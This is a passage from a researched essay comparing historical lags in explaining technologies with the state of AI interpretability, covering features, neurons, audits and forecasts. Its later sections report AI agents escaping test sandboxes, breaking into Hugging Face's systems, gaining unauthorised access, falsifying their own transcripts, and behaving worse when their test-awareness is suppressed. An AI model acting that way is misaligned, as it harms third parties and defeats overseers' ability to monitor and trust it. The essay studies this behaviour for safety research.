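It also assumes that engineers explain parts at a steady rate, but one principle can explain many parts at once. In year 10, a single discovery that explained another 180 parts would bring coverage back to 50%. Carnot's limit was such a discovery, since it applies to every heat engine, including types that nobody had built yet. A critic who extrapolates falling coverage assumes that no such principle will be found.

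Understanding falls further behind when interactions between parts are counted. At the start, engineers can explain both parts in about 25% of all possible pairs, but by year 10 this falls to about 4%.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on such interactions after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He argued that two properties together make a system prone to accidents that nobody can prevent. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that each step leads to the next with so little slack that nobody has time to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and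 a university is complex but has plenty of slack.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, whether or not they are common. *Book Review*, on an Ohio University site, quotes him: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He also thought that extra safeguards could make things worse by adding parts that can interact. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that the United States should close its nuclear plants.

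Other researchers replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few disasters. Examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control. People in them report small failures, distrust simple explanations of what went wrong and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. On this view, most accidents come from poor management and are preventable.

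*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticised both schools, pointing out that the best-known high-reliability organisations don't run the kind of system Perrow was worried about. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, limit how planes pass between sectors and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The researchers who studied these organisations themselves wrote that staff knew almost everything technical about their work. So the examples don't show that good management can make up for missing knowledge.

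Dulac and colleagues contrast them with the space shuttle. Foam kept breaking off its fuel tank during launches, and after two decades engineers still did not fully understand why. NASA flew it anyway, with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. But Dulac and colleagues also found Perrow too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra protective devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, loosen the links between parts, or limit the damage from causes they never foresaw, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks for an unexpected reason.

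The flash crash fits Perrow's theory best of the cases in the four fields. Min and Borch note that trading programs all monitor the same order books and react to one another too fast for people to intervene. Many programs stopped trading when their data looked wrong, as their owners had intended, and this removed buyers just when the market needed them. The precaution was sensible for one firm but harmful when many firms took it at once. Firms still need such precautions. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after dormant code started sending orders by mistake.

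Min and Borch say that pauses and halts made the 2010 crash worse, as Perrow would predict. Their argument is only partly convincing, because they also report that the markets recovered after the five-second pause in Chicago. The effect of that pause is disputed, but a pause loosens coupling instead of adding a backup, which favours Dulac and colleagues over Perrow.

The theory applies less well elsewhere. Steam boilers were tightly coupled but simple, since they burst when the pressure exceeded the strength of the iron. Medicines act on a very complex system, but harm to one patient rarely spreads to the next. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US patient-safety site, finds that many health-care organisations are complex enough for the theory but only hospitals are tightly coupled. Log4Shell involved an unplanned interaction between Log4j and Java, but both worked as designed, whereas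 Perrow concentrated on parts that fail.

Perrow's main example has also turned out less alarming than he feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts Three Mile Island as the only large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States and puts its projected deaths from radiation at zero. A defender of Perrow can fairly answer that normal accidents may be rare, but that makes the theory hard to test.

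Perrow's theory also has little bearing on explanation lags, because it concerns what operators can work out in the minutes before a disaster. Investigators have months to work out what happened. For example, a presidential commission reported on the causes of the Three Mile Island accident seven months after it occurred.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described a different problem of timing. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", because factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology and some people have an interest in keeping it.

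Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. He did not think control was hopeless, and he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep alternatives available and to avoid depending on a few very large installations.

Log4j is a good example of the dilemma. Nobody knew about the flaw when it would have been easy to remove, and by the time Chen Zhaojun reported it, thousands of other packages contained the code. Thalidomide fits only the first half of the dilemma. Doctors learned of the harm too late, but Grünenthal could then withdraw the drug quickly, because patients could take other sedatives and no other product depended on it.

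The knowledge about steamboats came early, but Congress didn't pass its strict law until 16 years after the Franklin Institute's experiments. Stock exchanges acted quickly after the flash crash and started pausing trading in individual shares about a month later. But the main exchanges still process messages one at a time, more than a decade after Budish and his colleagues proposed auctions that would end the speed races.

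*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and finds it real but less severe than its most pessimistic versions suggest. Control has tended to work when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, when builders can put precautions into a few expensive facilities, as with reactors and airliners, or when the danger comes from research rather than a product already in use. Control is harder when the harm arises in a new way, when the risk depends largely on how people react, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear boundaries.

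The article gives cars as an example of control catching up. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. The article adds that this pattern counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden or irreversible damage.

Collingridge's dilemma concerns knowledge of a technology's effects, which usually comes long before knowledge of its mechanisms. Doctors could stop giving thalidomide to pregnant women decades before anyone knew how it caused birth defects. A long explanation lag therefore makes the dilemma worse mainly when people can't recognise the harm without knowing the mechanism, or when they can't find a substitute and need to make the technology itself safer.

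### Disasters and steady funding

Airliners are the strongest case for learning from disasters. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (2024), estimates from accident rates that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. To design a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate the conditions that arise about that often. Each tenfold improvement requires them to anticipate conditions ten times rarer, and no laboratory can test for a billion hours. Downer argues that manufacturers reached this level of reliability by investigating crashes and near misses for decades. The Comet inquiry is an early example of such an investigation.

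But this worked only because the aircraft changed slowly. Engineers learn less from a disaster when the design that failed has already been replaced. By Downer's account, manufacturers delayed or gave up attractive new materials and designs, partly so that lessons from old failures would still apply.

Medicine is the better example of steady funding. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (2023) examined 387 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019, which had 235 known targets. It found about 272,000 papers on the drugs and another 2.3 million on the targets. Most of this work was presumably ordinary research that no disaster had prompted. The number of papers suggests how much background work a designed drug can draw on, though it doesn't show how much the papers explained.

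Disasters seem to help most with explaining a particular failure. They leave wreckage to examine and make governments willing to pay for investigations, as the Treasury did after the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded. They help less with finding a general mechanism when the necessary tools don't exist. Even the thalidomide disaster did not quickly lead to an explanation of how the drug damages embryos.

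### Simplifying instead of explaining

People who can't explain a complicated system can sometimes replace it with one they can explain. In air traffic control, the clearest example, designers separated the sectors and the planes mainly for safety, but this also gave each controller a problem small enough for one person to understand. The team that proved the seL4 operating-system core correct had a similar advantage because the core was small.

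Dulac and colleagues say that the most cost-effective safety measures often reduce complexity. They admit that designers usually add complexity for a reason, such as more functions or greater efficiency, but think simpler designs can usually meet the same basic goals. They don't count how often this is true, and it's easier to believe of a chemical plant than of a stock market, where many participants make their money by being fast.

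Few supervisors in the other fields have simplified anything in order to understand it. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered the audit trail but left the basic design of trading alone. Governments that promote software bills of materials ask companies to list their packages, not to use fewer. Chemists can design a drug to act on one protein, but they can't make the human body less complex.

Simplification also has drawbacks that a supervisor may not see. The bakery with 45 packages could drop one of the five its developer chose and write that code itself, which might remove about nine packages in all. It would have less to keep track of, but its developer would have to maintain the new code alone and might well introduce flaws that the package's many users would have caught.

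### Larger data sets

Most systematic studies of the delay between science and technology measure forward from the scientific discovery. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives about twenty years as a rule of thumb for the gap between a basic discovery and its technological impact in rich countries. *Timelines of translational science* (2017) found a longer gap for medicines, with a median of 36 years from the start of rapid growth in a research field to the first approved drug based on it. These figures don't measure how long it takes to understand a technology that is already useful, and there seems to be no large data set that does so across technologies.

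Patents offer some evidence about whether science or invention comes first. *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers* (2017) examined 526 links between emerging groups of patents and emerging scientific topics. In 79% of them the topic was identifiable before the patents, in 12% both appeared at the same time, and in 9% the patents came first. This suggests that invention sometimes comes before science, but the sample understates how often, because an inventor who works by trial and error may have no papers to cite. Only 142 of 6,543 patent groups cited any of the topics.

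*Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* (2017) used the growth of published research to date when each field became "established", then checked whether drugs were approved before or after that point. Of the 65 drugs that researchers had found by their effects, 44 (68%) were approved before the field was established, compared with only 10 of the 73 (14%) biological drugs and drugs designed for a target. This large difference is unsurprising, since nobody can design a drug for a target that biologists have not yet studied. Even an established field may not have explained how a particular drug works.

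*Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* (2025) is the closest thing to a record of how long explanation lags behind technology. It covers 433 new targets of drugs approved since 2000 and, for each kind of evidence, identifies the year when the most novel support appeared for a link between the target and the disease. That peak tended to come after approval for earlier drugs and before approval for later ones. The switch happened around 2015 for most kinds of evidence and around 2005 for animal studies.

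Explanation now seems to come before use, and some of that change is probably real, because companies have started choosing targets first. But recent drugs have had little time for a later peak to appear, so the method would produce part of this trend even if nothing had changed.

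## How much of today's AI models can researchers explain?

Anthropic's interpretability team wrote of modern language models on its site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Yet an AI model ought to be easier to explain than a drug or a market, because researchers can copy it exactly, run it on the same input as often as they like, read every number inside it and switch off any part to see what changes. Pharmacologists can't do that to a patient, and nobody can rerun a market event such as the flash crash.

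### What engineers know about a model

Engineers know a language model's architecture because they designed it. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. Each list passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, one component (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and another (the MLP block) does arithmetic on each token separately. Both add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

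Engineers also know the training procedure. A program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In later stages the program rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly.

The working parts of an MLP block are its neurons. In simplified form, each neuron calculates

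a = f(w · x),

where x is the list of numbers for the current token, w is the neuron's own list of weights and f is a simple function that shrinks some signals towards zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a × v to the running list, where v is another fixed list of weights. Anyone with the weights can therefore work out exactly what each neuron does to the numbers.

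Researchers don't know what most of these numbers stand for, or how billions of such steps produce a diagnosis or a poem. They are in the same position as Lucie, the mortgage applicant who saw every step of the arithmetic behind her credit score but still didn't know why it was 550.

### Features and circuits

Early research on image models was encouraging. Amodei describes a neuron that responded to cars and took its input partly from neurons that responded to wheels, provided the wheels were at the bottom. But when he and his colleagues at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

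Their explanation was superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. A network with two neurons could represent three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Jazz | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 gives −0.5 for both cars and jazz, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them, but the values of both neurons together identify each concept. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely come up at once, because if all three did, both neurons would give zero.

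Researchers call a combination such as (−0.5, 0.87) a feature if it corresponds to a recognisable concept. To find features in a real model, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the neurons' activations as a sum of a few entries from a very long dictionary:

activations ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature and each s is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Training penalises both a poor approximation and the use of too many features. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the passages in which a feature is strong and give it a name. Anthropic found a feature for genres of music that express discontent. When its researchers increased the strength of a feature they had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations, which was good evidence that the label was right.

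By April 2025 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put coverage at about 3% at most. That figure is very rough, because nobody has counted the concepts in a model and researchers choose in advance how many entries a dictionary of features will have. Researchers can also find a feature without knowing what the model does with it.

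Researchers study how a model uses its features by tracing circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to activate one for Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published this circuit in 2025. They tested it by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is explanatory understanding on a small scale, because the researchers could predict what the model would do in a condition that was new to it. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits.

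Sparse autoencoders also disappointed some of their users. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The autoencoders' approximation of a model's internal activity always left a significant error, and nobody could say how small the error had to be for the results to be trustworthy. The team had predicted that a detector built from the features the autoencoders found would work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary detector, but this mostly proved false. They still found sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals that distinguish people the model has facts about from people it doesn't.

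### Are single neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped introduce the idea of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, so the spread was never evidence of storage.

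He also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed for other reasons. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them easy to interpret at every size. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the main reason neurons are hard to interpret, the small networks should have had neurons that mixed cars with something unrelated.

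For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Some neurons look stranger than they are because their functions broadened during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

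In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron have all changed, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure progress on a fixed task. Cammarata acknowledges the problem with the definition. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, and whether that counts as one job or three depends on how weak a response the researcher includes. He advises readers to treat the number as a rough guide.

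In Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests on a newer Qwen model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model's output at any moment seems to depend mostly on a small share of its neurons.

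They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible guesses of this kind could have repaired. The method worked for strong activations. The team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

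Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the running list. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

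Researchers have used the Jacobian lens to read what a neuron adds. The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would alter the model's later output, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some texts contribute so much noise that they corrupt the average, and built a version that discards them.

The most direct objection concerns model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai, points out that Goodfire's figures on weak activations came from one model. It tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

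| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group also found that Goodfire's own model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 8%, when the count includes a block that handles every token.

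These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the group plans to test next. But they suggest that researchers could describe every neuron correctly and still be unable to say how the neurons combine to produce an answer, much as a programmer can understand each of the bakery's 45 packages but not all their interactions. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model make about 41 billion pairs, over 400 times as many as in the smallest.

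Goodfire also has a commercial interest in favorable results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that its CEO, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Interpretability methods may find meaning in a network where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 meaningless signals should produce about 50 false positives.

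The AI version used BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on its internal numbers. The probe could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. A likely reason is that even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so the probe itself can learn which numbers go with "terrible". The paper cites other studies that found apparently meaningful features and circuits in random networks.

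The paper's first remedy is to run the same method on a randomised copy of the model and see how much better it does on the real one. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false findings and made others look much smaller. It doesn't solve the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. Suppose a model can get from "Dallas" to "Austin" either through "Texas" or through a memorised link. A researcher who switches off only one route will see no change in the answer, and may wrongly conclude that the route does nothing.

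This critique applies most strongly to claims based on labels or probes alone. It applies less to the Dallas circuit, where replacing a feature changed the answer as predicted, or to Goodfire's 73%, which would be hard to get from meaningless descriptions. Tigges and colleagues also compared their neurons with random directions in the same model. Even so, a successful intervention shows one way to control an answer, and the model may normally produce that answer differently.

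### The goal for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Researchers could meet this goal without fully explaining a model, just as a doctor can detect a fever without knowing its cause. But it would be hard to tell whether they had met it, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

Researchers therefore plant problems and see whether others can find them. In one exercise Amodei describes, a red team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task. Several blue teams worked out what was wrong, some using interpretability tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after extra training and found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. Neurons were also better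 than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But people can plant only problems they have thought of, so success in these exercises may overstate how many real problems the tools would catch.

In the best-known success with a real model, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. Lindsey's team calculated the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model ran. Nanda and colleagues report that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, and ordinary tests had missed this behaviour. Researchers still have to show that such an increase reflects how the model would behave when unobserved and isn't a side effect of disturbing it.

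Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. Its eight main claims include that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed. None of the eight is that researchers can explain how the models work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

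The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

As of December 2026, researchers have used interpretability to detect some important problems, but there is no public evidence that it can reliably detect most of them. If Amodei's 2027 target meant the end of that year, Anthropic has another year to meet it.

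### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that their DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Experiments are also harder to interpret because when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts compensate. The team now picks a practical problem, defines a task to measure its progress, and tries the simplest method first. For Sonnet 4.5, a direction in the model's activations derived from one pair of prompts had worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing.

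Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda's team put it less strongly in their post, saying they could not rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and money, and calling it one bet among several.

Critics think this approach will crowd out the research that matters most. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody can say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have done if limited to plans that would produce useful results within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers judge work by whether it beats methods that ignore a model's internals, the surviving work will be whatever won the comparison, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding.

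The history of the steam engine supports both sides. Cornish engineers doubled their engines' performance by publishing measurements and copying what worked, which is close to what DeepMind recommends. Carnot's theory had almost no practical effect for years, so a mine owner judging it by results would have dropped it.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that his team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science, including studying models at other levels of abstraction.

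One of his reasons is that monitorability may be falling. A model that has to write out its steps to solve a problem leaves a record people can check, but a more capable model may do the same work inside its layers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. When supervisors have lacked explanations of a technology, they have often relied on watching what it does, which becomes harder if less of a model's activity is visible.

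DeepMind changed direction partly because, its researchers said, the ambitious work had gone worse than they hoped. Lindsey mostly cited urgent need. Both changes also reflect some maturity in the tools, which had become useful before anyone had a complete account of a model. Two leading teams are now putting less effort into full explanation, so coverage will probably grow more slowly than it otherwise would. DeepMind made its decision almost a year before the new results on neurons, and those results may have made the ambitious goal look more achievable than it did then.

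### Reconstructing what agents did

Lindsey's other reasons include a growing need to investigate incidents. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free AI access and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

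They had planned a single two-day visit but went back twice, partly because their first sets of transcripts were incomplete. METR published its account on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That was quick compared with the reconstruction of the 2010 flash crash, which took almost five months, but the account covers what the agents did and wrote rather than the computation behind their decisions. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry accepts that the available tools might not have worked on such a complicated episode anyway.

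Even finding incidents takes a lot of work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone undetected since January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. A person spending five minutes on each of those would need nearly 400 working years. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

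Written reasoning was still informative in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI, quoted by Henry, says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. But METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed better falsifications.

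## What do the historical lags imply for interpretability timelines?

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on researchers having a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He wants developers to use this "MRI for AI" much as doctors use MRI scans, to find a problem such as a tendency to lie or seek power, treat it, and scan again to see whether the treatment is working. But he also thought companies might build what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought partial progress would still help, because each advance in interpretability lets developers find more problems.

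### When will very capable AI arrive?

On some forecasts, interpretability has little time left to catch up. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that in 2027 a company will probably be able to build AI that it would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

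Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They published quickly and admit their modelling may contain errors. Their earlier forecasts were somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, and later revised this to about 75%.

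Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of a less demanding milestone, "minimal AGI", by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected AI that matches the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, to take another three to six years.

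A larger panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, said 2047.

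| Forecast | Kind of AI | Date | Amodei's scanner, if it arrives in 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | 3–8 years late |
| Legg | Does the mental tasks most people do | 50% chance by 2028 | 2–7 years late |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | 12–17 years early |
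| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | 15–20 years early |

The different definitions explain some, but not most, of the gap. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as the panel's.

The panel's dates are probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In the panel's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at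 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Still, forecasters who underestimate the next 18 months of progress could be right about a distant date if the last parts of every job turn out to be hard to automate.

### A calculation from the lags

The historical lags can give a rough chance of explaining AI models in time. Suppose that researchers have the same chance of success every year, however long they have already tried, and that half of comparable technologies get an explanation within M years. The chance of an explanation within t years is then

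P = 1 − 0.5^(s × t / M),

where s is how many times faster research runs now than it did in the historical cases. With a median lag of 40 years and no speed-up, the chance of success within five years is 1 − 0.5^(5/40), or about 8%. If research runs ten times faster, five years count as 50 and the chance rises to about 58%.

Both inputs are assumptions. Forty years is between the lag for aeroplane wings and the lags for famous drugs, and nobody has measured a tenfold speed-up. The closest thing to a measurement is the 1.7 above, which concerns overall AI progress at one company and may not apply to interpretability. The table gives the chance of an explanation within five years under other assumptions.

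| Median lag, if this case were typical | Years | No speed-up | 1.7 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane wing | 15 | 21% | 32% | 90% |
| Illustration above | 40 | 8% | 14% | 58% |
| Seven famous drugs | At least 69 | 5% or less | 8% or less | 39% or less |
| Steam engine, to Carnot | 112 | 3% | 5% | 27% |

The formula can therefore give almost any answer from 3% to 90%, depending on the case and speed-up chosen. It is more useful for finding out what a forecast assumes. If Amodei's strong bet means an 80% chance of success within ten years, his median wait is about four years. Of the general theories in this record, only the telescope's came faster. He could reasonably reply that he expects research to go much faster than in the past, but then his forecast depends mainly on the speed-up.

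The timing of the speed-up also matters. Suppose the median lag is 40 years, and research runs at 1.7 times its normal speed for one year, then at ten times its normal speed for four more years, once AI researchers as good as the best humans arrive. The chance of success is 51% over the five years but only 3% in the first. Nearly all of the progress would happen after developers had built the AI they wanted to understand first, and they would have to trust that AI to do the research.

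The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful. If each year's work makes success in the next year more likely, the chance is lower early on and higher later. In a simple model where the yearly chance rises in proportion to the time already spent, a 40-year median implies a 1% chance of success in the first five years, and a tenfold speed-up raises that to 66%. Interpretability has been under way for about a decade, so its chance without a speed-up should be higher than 1%, but nobody knows how much of the necessary work has been done.

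### Which standard of explanation?

Most of the lags in the table above measure the time until specialists accepted an explanation of a mechanism. Amodei asks only for reliable detection, which is a lower standard. Doctors recognised the harm from thalidomide about four years after it went on sale, but researchers took at least 53 years to explain its mechanism. If a four-year lag were typical of detection, the formula would give a 58% chance of achieving it within five years without any speed-up.

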